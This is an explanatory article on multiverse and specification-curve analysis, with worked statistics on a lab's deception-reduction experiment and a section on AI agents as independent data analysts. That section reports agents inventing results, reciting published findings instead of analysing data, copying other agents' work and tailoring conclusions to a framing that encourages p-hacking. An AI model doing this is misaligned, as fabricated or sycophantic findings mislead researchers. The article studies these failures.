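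Suppose the lab treats "adjust for caveats or don't" as one of five analytic choices, each with two options, and the other four barely affect the result. Sixteen specifications will give reductions of about 17 points, and the other 16 will give reductions of about 2 points. The median will be about 9.5 points, far from every estimate, and only half of the specifications will be significant. A reader who saw only those summaries would conclude that the effect was fragile, even though the 16 specifications that estimate the effect of the training all agree.

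Caveats are a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Controlling for the topic of the question doesn't cause the same problem, because the lab chose the questions before either model answered them, so the training can't have changed the topics. In a randomised experiment, researchers can avoid controlling for a mediator by controlling only for variables that the treatment could not have affected.

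In observational studies, leaving a variable out can be just as harmful. A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, as age might affect both exercise and mortality, and leaving it out biases the estimate. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a study of mortality that ran every combination of 13 control variables, including diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. Each of these could be a mediator or a confounder, depending on which variable's effect on mortality the researchers were testing. Either way, adding it should change the estimate, so the change doesn't show that the result is unstable.

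The estimate adjusted for caveats still helps answer a different question, whether the training would reduce deception if it did not change how often the model adds caveats. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) points out that a mediator may be forbidden when estimating the total effect but required when estimating this kind of direct effect. If difficult questions prompt both more caveats and more deception, the analyst must also control for difficulty. The lab could reasonably report both effects, but in separate grids.

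Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated a similar problem by simulating 300 people for whom a rise of one standard deviation in inflammation directly increased depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They then ran every combination of 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, without asking whether the options were equally good. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01. Only 27% were significant, some positive and some negative.

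Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue, which half of the specifications did. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so fatigue is a *collider*. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because they are depressed. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association between inflammation and depression, which offsets the real positive effect.

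When Del Giudice and Gangestad compared the options first, they kept only two measures of inflammation, three outlier rules and one set of controls that excluded fatigue. All six specifications gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. The estimates fell short of 0.20 because the biomarkers measured inflammation imperfectly.

However, a real researcher might not know whether depression causes fatigue or fatigue causes depression. If fatigue causes depression, fatigue is a mediator, and an analyst estimating the direct effect of inflammation should control for it. Six specifications that did so gave nonsignificant estimates between −0.04 and 0.01. The two causal models fit the data equally well, so Del Giudice and Gangestad classified the choice as type U and reported two grids. The grids give conflicting answers, but they show that further research would have to establish the direction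 of causation. The single median of 0.01 hides this conflict and is wrong by a wide margin.

### Grids that are too narrow or too broad

A researcher can make almost any result look robust by varying only things that don't matter. Linde and colleagues imagine someone calculating the mean of a billion observations, then recalculating it a million times, each time leaving out one observation close to the mean. All million results would agree, without testing any choice that could have changed the answer. A more realistic version in the deception experiment would be to test a dozen thresholds for ambiguous questions while always using the same AI judge.

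Poor specifications accumulate quickly. If a researcher includes one good option and one bad option for each of five choices, only 1 in 32 specifications, about 3%, will use the good option every time. With two bad options for each choice, the share falls to 1 in 243, or 0.4%. Adding such specifications makes the median less informative, even though the analysis looks more thorough.

The largest dispute of this kind concerns a 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are often not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, including some that violated the assumptions of regression. When she removed most of those, the estimates became more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that their method helps researchers identify which assumptions matter most for their question.

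Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, see this reply as a shift in position. The original conclusion relied on counting how many estimates were significant and in which direction, which makes sense only if every specification deserves to be counted. Identifying influential assumptions is less demanding, because a reader can see how a doubtful option changes the result and then set that option aside. A broad grid is therefore more useful for finding which choices matter than for estimating an effect or judging whether it exists.

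There is no correct number of specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad expect some readers to find a grid of six too small to be credible, and urge those readers to resist that intuition. Their simulation supports this advice, since six well-chosen specifications came much closer to the truth than 1,216 chosen indiscriminately. But they knew which options were good in the simulation. A researcher who is less certain and prunes a grid to six may remove the specifications that would have exposed a mistake.

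### Who decides what is defensible

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, doubt that rules of this kind can produce agreement, and write that "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse". They consider the distinction between the three types of choice sensible in theory, but point out that applying it requires knowledge of the subject and of statistics, and researchers differ in both. They also expect type U choices to be common in social science, where researchers are often unsure what causes what. Running a separate grid for each possibility makes the analysis harder to carry out and to read.

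In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Hullman sees no reason to expect people to agree on a grid more easily than on a single analysis. She compares it to asking a group to agree on a twelve-course tasting menu when they could be choosing between two kinds of pizza. A grid contains more decisions than a single analysis, so critics have more to object to.

The comparison is slightly unfair to multiverse analysis, because researchers choosing a single analysis have to reject one of the options they disagree about, whereas a grid can include both. Two researchers who prefer different but equally good outlier rules can easily agree to run both. The argument is much stronger for control variables and measures, where one researcher may think that another's preferred option is wrong and that including it would distort the results.

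Rohrer and colleagues do not oppose the method. Gelman helped to introduce it, and Rohrer has used a specification curve to argue that birth order has little effect on personality. They think the rules for inclusion depend on whether a multiverse is used to criticise a study, to persuade readers or to draw conclusions about the world. A critic who wants to show that a team could have reported something else can include any analysis the team might plausibly have run, even one with a different estimand. A researcher trying to learn the size of an effect can't include an analysis just because someone might plausibly have run it. Rohrer and colleagues worry that some researchers run every combination of control variables to avoid committing to a view about causes, but running more regressions can't supply that view.

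Simonsohn and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that competent researchers will disagree about which specifications to include, and they say a specification curve will help researchers debate the choice but won't settle it. Two researchers may reach different conclusions because they accept different specifications, or because they accept the same ones but each reported a different few. If both publish their full grids, readers can tell which has happened, which they often can't do from conventional papers.

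One critic of the hurricane study said the model should include an interaction between damage and the storm's intensity, while others said it should not include damage at all. Readers didn't have to settle that argument to see from the specification curve that the finding was weak. Even with the original team's most disputed decisions left in place, namely its choice of storms and its treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

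Researchers still disagreed about teenagers and technology after each side had published hundreds or thousands of specifications supporting its conclusion. Orben and Przybylski concluded from three datasets that any association between digital technology use and well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their decisions, built another specification curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. The two analyses did make the disagreement more specific, because the average association across all teenagers and all kinds of screen use can be small even if one kind harms one group. Running more specifications would not settle whether to study the average or the subgroup, because that depends on the research question.

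A published grid also shows only the disagreements that its builder chose to include. Short and colleagues therefore ask researchers to document every combination they reject and explain why. Linde and colleagues would also have independent experts check the grid and remove poor options before anyone runs it, so that the results can't influence which specifications are removed. But Rohrer and colleagues note that criticising even one analysis coherently takes some effort, and that criticising hundreds, each with its own flaws, may be impossible. Outside review is therefore most practical for a small grid in which the researcher has given a reason for every option.

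## Running, plotting and testing the full set

Running a grid gives one estimate and one p-value for every specification. The researcher then has to find out which choices make the estimates differ, and whether chance alone could have produced such a set of results. A small invented grid is enough to show both steps.

### Twelve specifications

Suppose a lab has 2,000 questions that give a chat model some reason to mislead the user. It assigns half of them at random to the model it had before a training change and the other half to the model it has now. The estimand is the change in how often users get misled, so a refusal counts as not deceptive in every specification. Three analytic choices remain:

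- The lab can use an AI judge or human raters to score the answers.
- It can define a refusal as an answer that contains nothing else (the strict rule), as any answer that declines the main question (the broad rule), or as any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" (the phrase rule).
- It can keep all the questions or drop the 200 in each half that are ambiguous.

Two scorers, three refusal rules and two sets of questions make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specifications. Each estimate in the table is the fall in the deception rate after training, in percentage points.

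| Estimate | p-value | Scorer | Refusal rule | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.218 | Human | Phrase | Clear only |
| 2.7 | 0.139 | Human | Phrase | All |
| 3.0 | 0.148 | AI | Phrase | Clear only |
| 3.9 | 0.035 | AI | Phrase | All |
| 4.5 | 0.037 | Human | Broad | Clear only |
| 4.5 | 0.020 | Human | Broad | All |
| 4.8 | 0.014 | Human | Strict | All |
| 5.0 | 0.022 | Human | Strict | Clear only |
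| 5.0 | 0.023 | AI | Broad | Clear only |
| 5.1 | 0.010 | AI | Broad | All |
| 5.4 | 0.007 | AI | Strict | All |
| 5.5 | 0.013 | AI | Strict | Clear only |

All 12 specifications show a reduction, and nine of the reductions are significant.

### Reading the curve

A specification curve plots this table with one column per specification. The upper panel shows each specification's estimate as a dot, ordered from smallest on the left to largest on the right, usually with a colour or a confidence interval to show which estimates are significant. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark below the dot of every specification that used it.

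The plot sorts the estimates, so the upper panel always rises from left to right, even for pure noise. The useful information is in the size and shape of the rise. A smooth slope suggests that several choices each move the result a little, while a sudden step suggests that one choice splits the results into groups. Adjusting for caveats would produce such a step in the experiment where half of the specifications gave a reduction of about 2 points and the other half about 17.

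In the lower panel, the reader looks for rows whose marks bunch together. Here the four marks for the phrase rule are all at the far left, and they include all three non-significant results. The marks for the AI judge tend to be toward the right. The marks for the two sets of questions are mixed along the whole row, so dropping the ambiguous questions makes little difference.

The lab can find out why the phrase rule matters by reading the answers it affects. Suppose both models sometimes write "I can't help with that" and then mislead the user anyway, and the old model does so more often. With the AI judge and all the questions, switching from the strict rule to the phrase rule reclassifies 60 of the old model's deceptive answers as refusals but only 45 of the new model's, which shrinks the reduction in deception from 5.4 points to 3.9. The phrase rule looks like a poor measure. The lab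 can report all 12 specifications, explain the problem, and show the eight that don't use the phrase rule separately. Because it has already seen the results, it shouldn't drop the other four without saying so and report that eight out of eight were significant.

Curves become hard to read as grids grow, since each extra two-option choice doubles the number of dots. In *IPMAN*, Linde and colleagues found that with 144 specifications, readers could barely connect the two panels. One solution is to draw several curves. Linde and colleagues split a grid of 960 specifications into six curves by algorithm and statistical model. Another is to shorten the lower panel, as Gao and Xiao did by including only the three choices that most often overturned the published result. *IPMAN* replaces the curve with a decision tree pruned to the most important choices, which makes it easier to see when two choices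 matter in combination.

### Summarising the estimates

The median reduction in the lab's grid is 4.65 points, the range is 2.5 to 5.5, and all 12 estimates have the expected sign. The lab should also report how much of the spread comes from each choice.

| Source of the spread | Average reduction under each option | Share of the spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rule | Strict 5.18, broad 4.78, phrase 3.03 | 85% |
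| Scorer | AI 4.65, human 4.00 | 10% |
| Questions | All 4.40, clear only 4.25 | 1% |
| Combinations of choices | | 4% |

The shares come from a standard analysis of variance. The average of all 12 estimates is 4.325, and their squared distances from it add up to 12.24. Four specifications use each refusal rule, and the averages for the three rules lie 0.85, 0.45 and 1.30 points from 4.325, so the choice of rule accounts for 4 × (0.85² + 0.45² + 1.30²) = 10.46, or 85% of the total. The last row of the table covers effects that depend on more than one choice. For example, with the AI judge, dropping ambiguous questions lowers the estimate by 0.9 points under the phrase rule but raises it by 0.1 under the strict rule. The shares add up to 100% only when the grid contains every combination of options.

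The range of estimates is not a confidence interval. For the specification with the AI judge, the strict rule and all the questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 9.3 points. In this experiment, the uncertainty from having only 2,000 questions is therefore much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of analysis, and a reader who saw only the range would think the lab knew the effect far more precisely than it does. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* also notes that the range does not show whether similar estimates have very different levels of uncertainty. A good report therefore gives confidence intervals for the individual estimates, or at least for the median and the extremes.

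### Why nine out of twelve is not a 75% chance

All 12 specifications use the same answers, so if chance sent harder questions to the old model, all 12 estimates would probably rise together. Nine significant results from one experiment are therefore much weaker evidence than nine from separate experiments. This is one reason it is wrong to read the nine significant results as a 75% chance that the training works, or as a vote of nine to three.

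Redundant options also distort the share of significant results. Suppose the lab adds three more lists of refusal phrases that catch nearly the same answers as the first. If each new list also gives one significant result out of four, the total becomes 12 out of 24, and the share falls from 75% to 50%, although the lab has learned nothing new about the training.

The specifications in the grid are also not a random sample from a population of possible analyses, so finding that 75% of them are significant would not mean that 75% of such a population would be. As *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* explains, a many-analysts study in effect weights each specification by how many analysts choose it, whereas a grid usually gives common and rare analyses the same weight. Density plots, which show how many specifications gave each estimate, can be misread in the same way. *IPMAN* warns of an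 "illusion of probability", in which readers take the peak of the plot for the most likely value of the effect, when it only shows which estimates were most common among the specifications.

The share of significant results also depends heavily on sample size. If the lab had found the same deception rates with half as many questions, none of the 12 results would have been significant, while 11 would have been with twice as many.

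Some researchers test whether the share of significant results exceeds the 5% expected by chance. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* ran 576 specifications for each term in its regressions and used a binomial test, which put the threshold at about 7.6% for a subset of 288. But a binomial test assumes the results are independent. It would give a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion for the lab's nine out of 12.

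The error can be large even in simple grids. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a tutorial for the R package specr, includes an example with 24 specifications. In 95% of the resamples with the effect removed, between 0 and 10 of the 24 were significant. A binomial test would treat as few as four significant specifications as evidence of an effect.

### The joint test

Simonsohn and colleagues deal with the overlap between specifications by finding out what the whole curve would look like if there were no effect. In a randomised experiment, the test works as follows:

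1. Run the full grid on the real data and record a summary, such as the number of significant results in the expected direction.
2. Shuffle the treatment labels. In the lab's experiment, this means randomly relabelling the answers as coming from the old or the new model, while leaving everything else about them unchanged. Any remaining association between training and deception is accidental.
3. Run all 12 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary. For a two-sided test, count the significant results in whichever direction is more common.
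4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually 500 or more.
5. Calculate the share of shuffles with a summary at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value.

In the invented example, 40 of 1,000 shuffles give nine or more significant results in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.04. Because the specifications overlap, a shuffle that produces one false positive tends to produce several. The test allows for this by running every shuffled dataset through the same 12 specifications.

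A p-value from 1,000 shuffles is an estimate, here with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.012, so the exact value could be above or below 0.05. With 10,000 shuffles the margin would be about ±0.004. More shuffles take little extra computation, and a lab with a result this close to the threshold should run them.

The number of significant results is a crude summary when specifications are very similar. If all 12 were identical, about 5% of shuffles would give 12 significant results and the rest would give none. The p-value could then never fall much below 0.05, however large the effect. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore also use the median estimate and a combined z-score in the final version of their method.

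The combined z-score, also called Stouffer's Z, is the sum of the z-scores of the K specifications divided by the square root of K. The lab's 12 z-scores add up to about 25.5, which gives a Z of about 7.4. For independent tests, any Z beyond ±1.96 would be significant, but with overlapping specifications Z easily passes that threshold by chance. In a second example from specr, which used data with no effect, Z was −5.32. A normal table would give a p-value of about 1 in 10 million, but resampling gave 0.128. Researchers should choose their main summary in advance, because picking the best of three p-values afterwards is another form of p-hacking.

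The shuffle has to match how the experiment assigned treatments. If both models had answered every question, the lab would swap the two labels within each question at random. If the lab had collected ten answers per question from one model, all ten would have to keep the same label.

### Removing the effect in observational data

Shuffling doesn't work for most observational data, because it also breaks the link between the treatment and the control variables. If people who exercise more are younger, shuffled exercise will no longer be related to age, and the shuffled datasets will not resemble the real one. Simonsohn and colleagues instead remove the estimated effect. If specification *k* estimates an effect *b*ₖ of treatment *x* on outcome *y*, the researcher calculates a new outcome for every row:

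*y*ₖ* = *y*ₖ − *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

If a specification estimates that each weekly hour of exercise raises a well-being score by 2 points, the researcher subtracts 6 points from the score of a person who exercises for three hours a week. Fitted to the adjusted scores, that specification would estimate an effect of exactly zero. The researcher then randomly draws as many rows as the original dataset has, with replacement, refits every specification to those same rows, and repeats this many times. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* ran this version of the test with 500 resamples.

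The subtraction works for linear models but can fail for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite for an outcome of exactly 0 or 1, so subtracting any finite effect leaves the outcome unchanged. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, point out that the "no effect" data still contain the effect. In their simulations, the test was too conservative for yes-or-no outcomes and gave too many false positives in most of the simulations with counts. Simonsohn and colleagues had found that the test's false-positive rate was at or just above 5% in their own simulation with counts, even though the individual regressions gave false positives more than 40% of the time. The test is therefore safer with linear models, and specr does not run it on logistic regressions.

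### What a significant joint test means

The joint test's null hypothesis is that the true effect is zero in every specification. Rejecting it means the effect is probably not zero in at least one. The lab's p-value of 0.04 does not show that the training reduces deception under the phrase rule, that all nine significant results are real, or that the true reduction is close to the median of 4.65 points.

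The joint test is easy to misuse when a grid mixes good and bad options. One confounded specification can make the whole grid's result significant, and many insensitive ones can hide a real effect. For this reason, specr's developers long hesitated to include a joint test, and they consider it futile when the options are not equally justified.

### The hurricane names

The hurricane study shows why a large majority of results in one direction can be weak evidence. In the 2015 version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues estimated how many more people a hurricane kills if it has a feminine name, then shuffled the names among the storms 500 times.

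| Summary of the 1,728 specifications | Observed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate | 1.63 extra deaths | 0.459 |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 | 0.156 |
| Significant estimates with the predicted sign | 37 | 0.850 |

Almost 99% of the estimates had the predicted sign. But the specifications overlap so much that about 16% of the shuffled datasets gave results at least as one-sided. The 37 significant results were even weaker evidence, since 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least as many. If every specification had a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce 86 significant results on average.

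Simonsohn and colleagues applied the same test to a well-known experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers in all 90 specifications, but the p-value for the sign alone was 0.125. The evidence was much stronger for the other two summaries, a median difference of 3.1 percentage points and 85 significant results out of 90, each with a p-value below 0.002. The experiment also found that Black applicants benefited less from a better CV. The p-value for that finding was 0.030 using the median but 0.162 using the number of significant results, so a researcher who chose the summary after seeing the results could have called the finding either robust or fragile.

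The hurricane estimates ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more. The lower panel of the curve showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options, including a linear regression, the logarithm of the damage and no control for the year. Specifications that didn't control for the year were common at both ends of the curve. They made up about half of those with the lowest estimates but only about 20% of those near the median. Comparing the average estimate with and without the control could miss this pattern, because the high and low estimates partly cancel out.

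The test assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is not quite true. Before 1979 nearly all the names were female, so an older storm had little chance of a male name. Shuffling names within each period would have matched the real naming process better. Even so, the data seem to offer little support for the original claim. They are consistent with no effect, or with an effect too small to detect in 94 storms, a few of which caused most of the deaths.

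### Finding out which specifications hold up

The joint test doesn't show which of the 12 specifications the lab can rely on. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, is a simple way to test them individually, but it is far too strict when specifications overlap. It allows for 12 separate chances of a false positive when there are really far fewer. In the lab's grid, it would raise the smallest p-value from 0.007 to 0.08, so none of the nine significant results would remain significant.

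Girardi and colleagues developed *post-selection inference in multiverse analysis* (PIMA) to correct for the overlap that actually exists. For each observation, PIMA works out how far the treatment is from what the control variables predict, and how far the outcome is from what they predict. It then multiplies the two differences. For a linear model, the contribution of observation *i* is proportional to

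(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)

where *x̂*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ are the predictions. If the treatment is associated with the outcome, most of the products will tend to have the same sign and their sum will be large. If there is no association, positive and negative products should roughly cancel out, and changing some of their signs at random should make little difference. The method uses this as follows:

1. Add up the products for each specification and divide by the standard deviation of the sum, so that the specifications are comparable.
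2. Flip the signs of a random set of observations, using the same flips in every specification, and recalculate all the sums.
3. Record the largest sum in the grid, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each specification, calculate how often the largest sum from the flipped data was at least as large as its own real sum. In the simplest version of the method, this is its adjusted p-value.

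A researcher who picks the best of 12 results is therefore comparing it with the best of 12 results they would get if there were no effect. They can legitimately choose a specification after seeing all the results, as long as they fixed the grid beforehand. PIMA also gives a p-value for the whole grid and a lower limit on the proportion of specifications with a real effect.

Girardi and colleagues applied the method to a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about their willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared answers from before, during and after the 2020 lockdown, modelling each of four control variables in three ways, which gave 81 specifications. The difference between answers before and after lockdown was significant in all 81 after correction, while the difference between answers before and during lockdown was significant in none.

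The comparison of the periods during and after lockdown was significant in 29 of the 81 specifications. These included all 27 that assumed a straight-line relationship with age, but only 2 of the 54 that allowed a curve. The credibility of this result depends on whether a straight line is adequate, which PIMA cannot determine. An adjusted p-value corrects for picking the best of many results, but it still assumes that the specification behind it is sound.

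The original method also assumes independent observations, so it would be wrong for an experiment with several answers to each question. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to grouped data by summarising each group and then flipping the signs of whole groups. With either method, adding weak specifications to a grid makes real effects harder to detect.

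### Computing time and sampling

The joint test requires far more computing than the curve. The hurricane study's 500 shuffles of 1,728 specifications required fitting 864,000 models. That would take about five hours on a laptop at the speed of Poldrack's penguin analysis, which fitted 48 models in about a second. Simple regressions can be much faster. For example, specr refitted its 24 specifications 1,000 times in about two seconds. PIMA saves time by flipping signs instead of refitting the models.

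Generating and scoring the answers is usually the expensive part of an AI experiment, but the lab has to pay for it only once because each shuffle can reuse the stored scores. In every shuffle, though, the lab has to repeat any step that uses the treatment labels, such as removing outliers separately for each model.

When a researcher runs only a random sample of a large grid, the extremes are the hardest results to capture. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the highest 1% of estimates, but it takes about 3,000 to have the same chance of including one of the highest 0.1%. The 1st and 99th percentiles are therefore better summaries of a sampled grid than its minimum and maximum. A sample can also miss a particular combination of choices. Five choices with four options each give 1,024 combinations, and a sample of 200 will miss any particular one about 80% of the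 time.

The researcher should draw the sample of specifications before seeing any results and use the same sample in every shuffle. Drawing equal numbers of specifications for each option of the most important choices makes comparisons between those options more precise.

### Errors that every specification shares

A grid tests only the choices that vary within it. Suppose the lab's script accidentally cuts off the new model's answers after 50 words, removing many of the deceptive statements. All 12 specifications will show a reduction, and the joint test may well be significant, because the two sets of answers differ. If the script swaps the names of the two models, every estimate will have the wrong sign, but the joint p-value won't change.

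A poor measure can have the same effect. If many of the questions ask about facts the models don't know, both the AI judge and the human raters may mistake ignorance for deception. The hurricane study may have had a similar problem, because feminine names may differ from masculine ones in other ways, such as how threatening they sound. Simonsohn and colleagues noted that interpreting the original result properly would require controlling for such differences, but none of their 1,728 specifications did.

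Girardi and colleagues simulated a shared mistake by leaving two confounders out of every model. The false-positive rate rose above 30% in each specification and by the same amount in the combined test, so even perfect agreement across specifications would not have protected against false positives.

Bugs are especially hard to notice in a large grid. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (Gu, Jun and Althoff, 2023) presents a tool that runs a small set of specifications first, so that analysts see error messages before starting the full run. In the lab's grid, three specifications can cover every option, and six can cover every pair of options. But Gu and colleagues point out that a grid can run without error messages and still be wrong, for example because a formula is badly specified.

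Each specification should be significant in about 5% of the shuffled datasets, so one that is significant in 20% probably has a faulty standard error. The code for the joint test also needs checking. An early development version of specr refitted each specification to too many rows, which made the p-values too small. Its developers now ask anyone who used that version to recalculate their results.

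The lab can also plant an effect of known size. If it changes 50 of the old model's 1,000 answers from honest to deceptive in the stored scores, the estimated reduction should grow by about 5 points in the specifications that use all the questions. If the estimate from one of these doesn't change, that specification has a bug or a rule that discards the changed answers. This test would not reveal that the script had cut off the answers before anyone scored them, so somebody still has to read a sample of the raw answers from both models.

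## What many independent AI analysts conclude from one dataset

The lab's 12 specifications all came from one list of choices, and whoever wrote the list could have left something out. The many-analysts studies avoided this problem by letting each team make its own choices, but each study took months or years to coordinate. An AI agent can now do one team's share of the work for a few dollars. A researcher can therefore give the same data and hypothesis to a hundred agents, let each one work from raw data to conclusion, and treat their answers as a distribution. That distribution is hard to interpret because its shape depends on which model did the work and how the researcher worded the request.

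### Steering by framing

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run 4,946 analyses on three datasets. The first was the football data on red cards. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents tested whether the assistance made tasks take longer. The third was a long series of American election surveys, and the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. Each agent received a fixed estimand and chose its own control variables, exclusions, model and standard errors, with a limit of 250 messages or one hour.

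The experiment varied the model (two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba) and the framing of the task. Of the five framings, one was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis while staying within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

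Agents declared the hypothesis supported more often under the fifth framing than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming trial. Most of this gap came from the instruction to search, since the sceptical and favourable framings gave fairly similar results. A user who only mentions the answer they expect will therefore probably not change the result much, but one who keeps asking for stronger evidence may well get it.

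*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, a February 2026 Stanford technical report by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, examines two widely used coding agents. Bertran and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can inappropriately tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answers they want. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates factual sycophancy in statistical analysis, where an agent changes a number to please its user, from tonal sycophancy, where it leaves the number alone but describes it more favourably.

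### What an AI audit removed

In pilot runs, a few agents invented their results, and others recited the published red-card findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit every run by reading its full transcript, including the code and intermediate output. The auditor rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no proper measure of uncertainty, and passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The table gives the percentage that the auditor rejected.

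| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Told to seek support | Encouraged to p-hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the two framings that asked for a search, often citing specification search and overstated conclusions in its comments. Excluding rejected runs narrowed the gap between framings, but the framing still shifted the share of supportive conclusions, and the television estimates still ranged from negative to positive. This is to be expected when an audit judges analyses individually. If an agent tries ten sound specifications and reports the most favourable, the reported analysis is still sound, and an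 auditor can object only if it sees the other nine. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could look for them in the transcript, but a journal reviewer usually gets only the report and the final code.

The auditor was also the same model as one of the four analysts, and that analyst had the lowest overall rejection rate, at 18%. It may have done the best work, or the auditor may have approved of habits the two share. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The auditor also missed some runs that got the direction of the effect wrong, calling the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. This mistake occurred in fewer than 1% of runs, and a simple script fixed all of them by comparing the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

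A pass or fail for the whole run also doesn't tell the researcher which choice was at fault. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that extracts the choices from each run's code and report and groups them without starting from a fixed list. The paper notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside that study's categories, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. Some choices appear only in the code, so a researcher who classifies runs from the agents' reports alone will miss them.

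### 150 agents and six hypotheses

Gao and Xiao first ran a pilot that repeated the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues with AI analysts. They gave 150 agents the trades and quotes for an American stock-index fund from 2015 to 2024, about 7 billion rows, and asked each agent to estimate the yearly change in six features of the market. The pilot, including two rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Gao and Xiao estimated that the human study took roughly 27 person-years. They had to isolate the agents from one another because in trial runs some agents found and copied other agents' work.

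The agents disagreed, often because of a single analytic choice. The table shows the interquartile range of their first estimates and the choice that best predicted those estimates.

| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Share of variance it explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Keep or ignore the sign of the measure | 17% |
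| Quoted bid–ask spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithm or raw level | 88% |
| Realised bid–ask spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithm or raw level | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the share price rose over the decade. Within each group, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one would not have known that others disagreed. Running more agents would not resolve the disagreement, because "volume" covers two different estimands.

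For three of the six hypotheses, the most influential choice accounted for no more than 21% of the variance. The figure for volatility may understate the importance of choosing between logarithms and raw levels. Estimates from agents that made the same choice had an interquartile range of at most 0.12 points, against 0.54 for all agents, so a few extreme estimates probably inflated the remaining variance. For market efficiency, even agents that chose the same measure disagreed. Among those that used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), the median trend was +1.6% a year for agents that ignored its sign and −0.6% for those that kept it.

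Agents running on different models tended to choose different methods. The pilot used 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long intervals. The two models' estimates differed significantly for all six hypotheses. The overall distribution of estimates therefore partly reflects the decision to run twice as many Sonnet agents as Opus agents.

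Gao and Xiao also ran the first stage with 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex models. The Codex and Claude agents agreed closely where the question left little room for interpretation, and both groups put the fall in quoted spreads at 6.2% a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the interquartile range for volume was only 1.7 points for Codex, compared with 10.7 for Claude. A researcher who had used only Codex would have concluded that there was little disagreement about the trend in volume.

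All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend by ordinary least squares. None averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, the method used by 58% of the human teams. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have favoured a trend line. Omitting the other method may not have made the agents' estimates much worse, because the human estimates from it were widely scattered. Still, a researcher who saw only the agents' answers would not have learned that most of the human experts used a different method.

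### Peer review and imitation

After the first stage, two AI reviewers rated and commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. The reviews led to many changes, but the estimates did not converge. Although 42% of agents switched to a different measure, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

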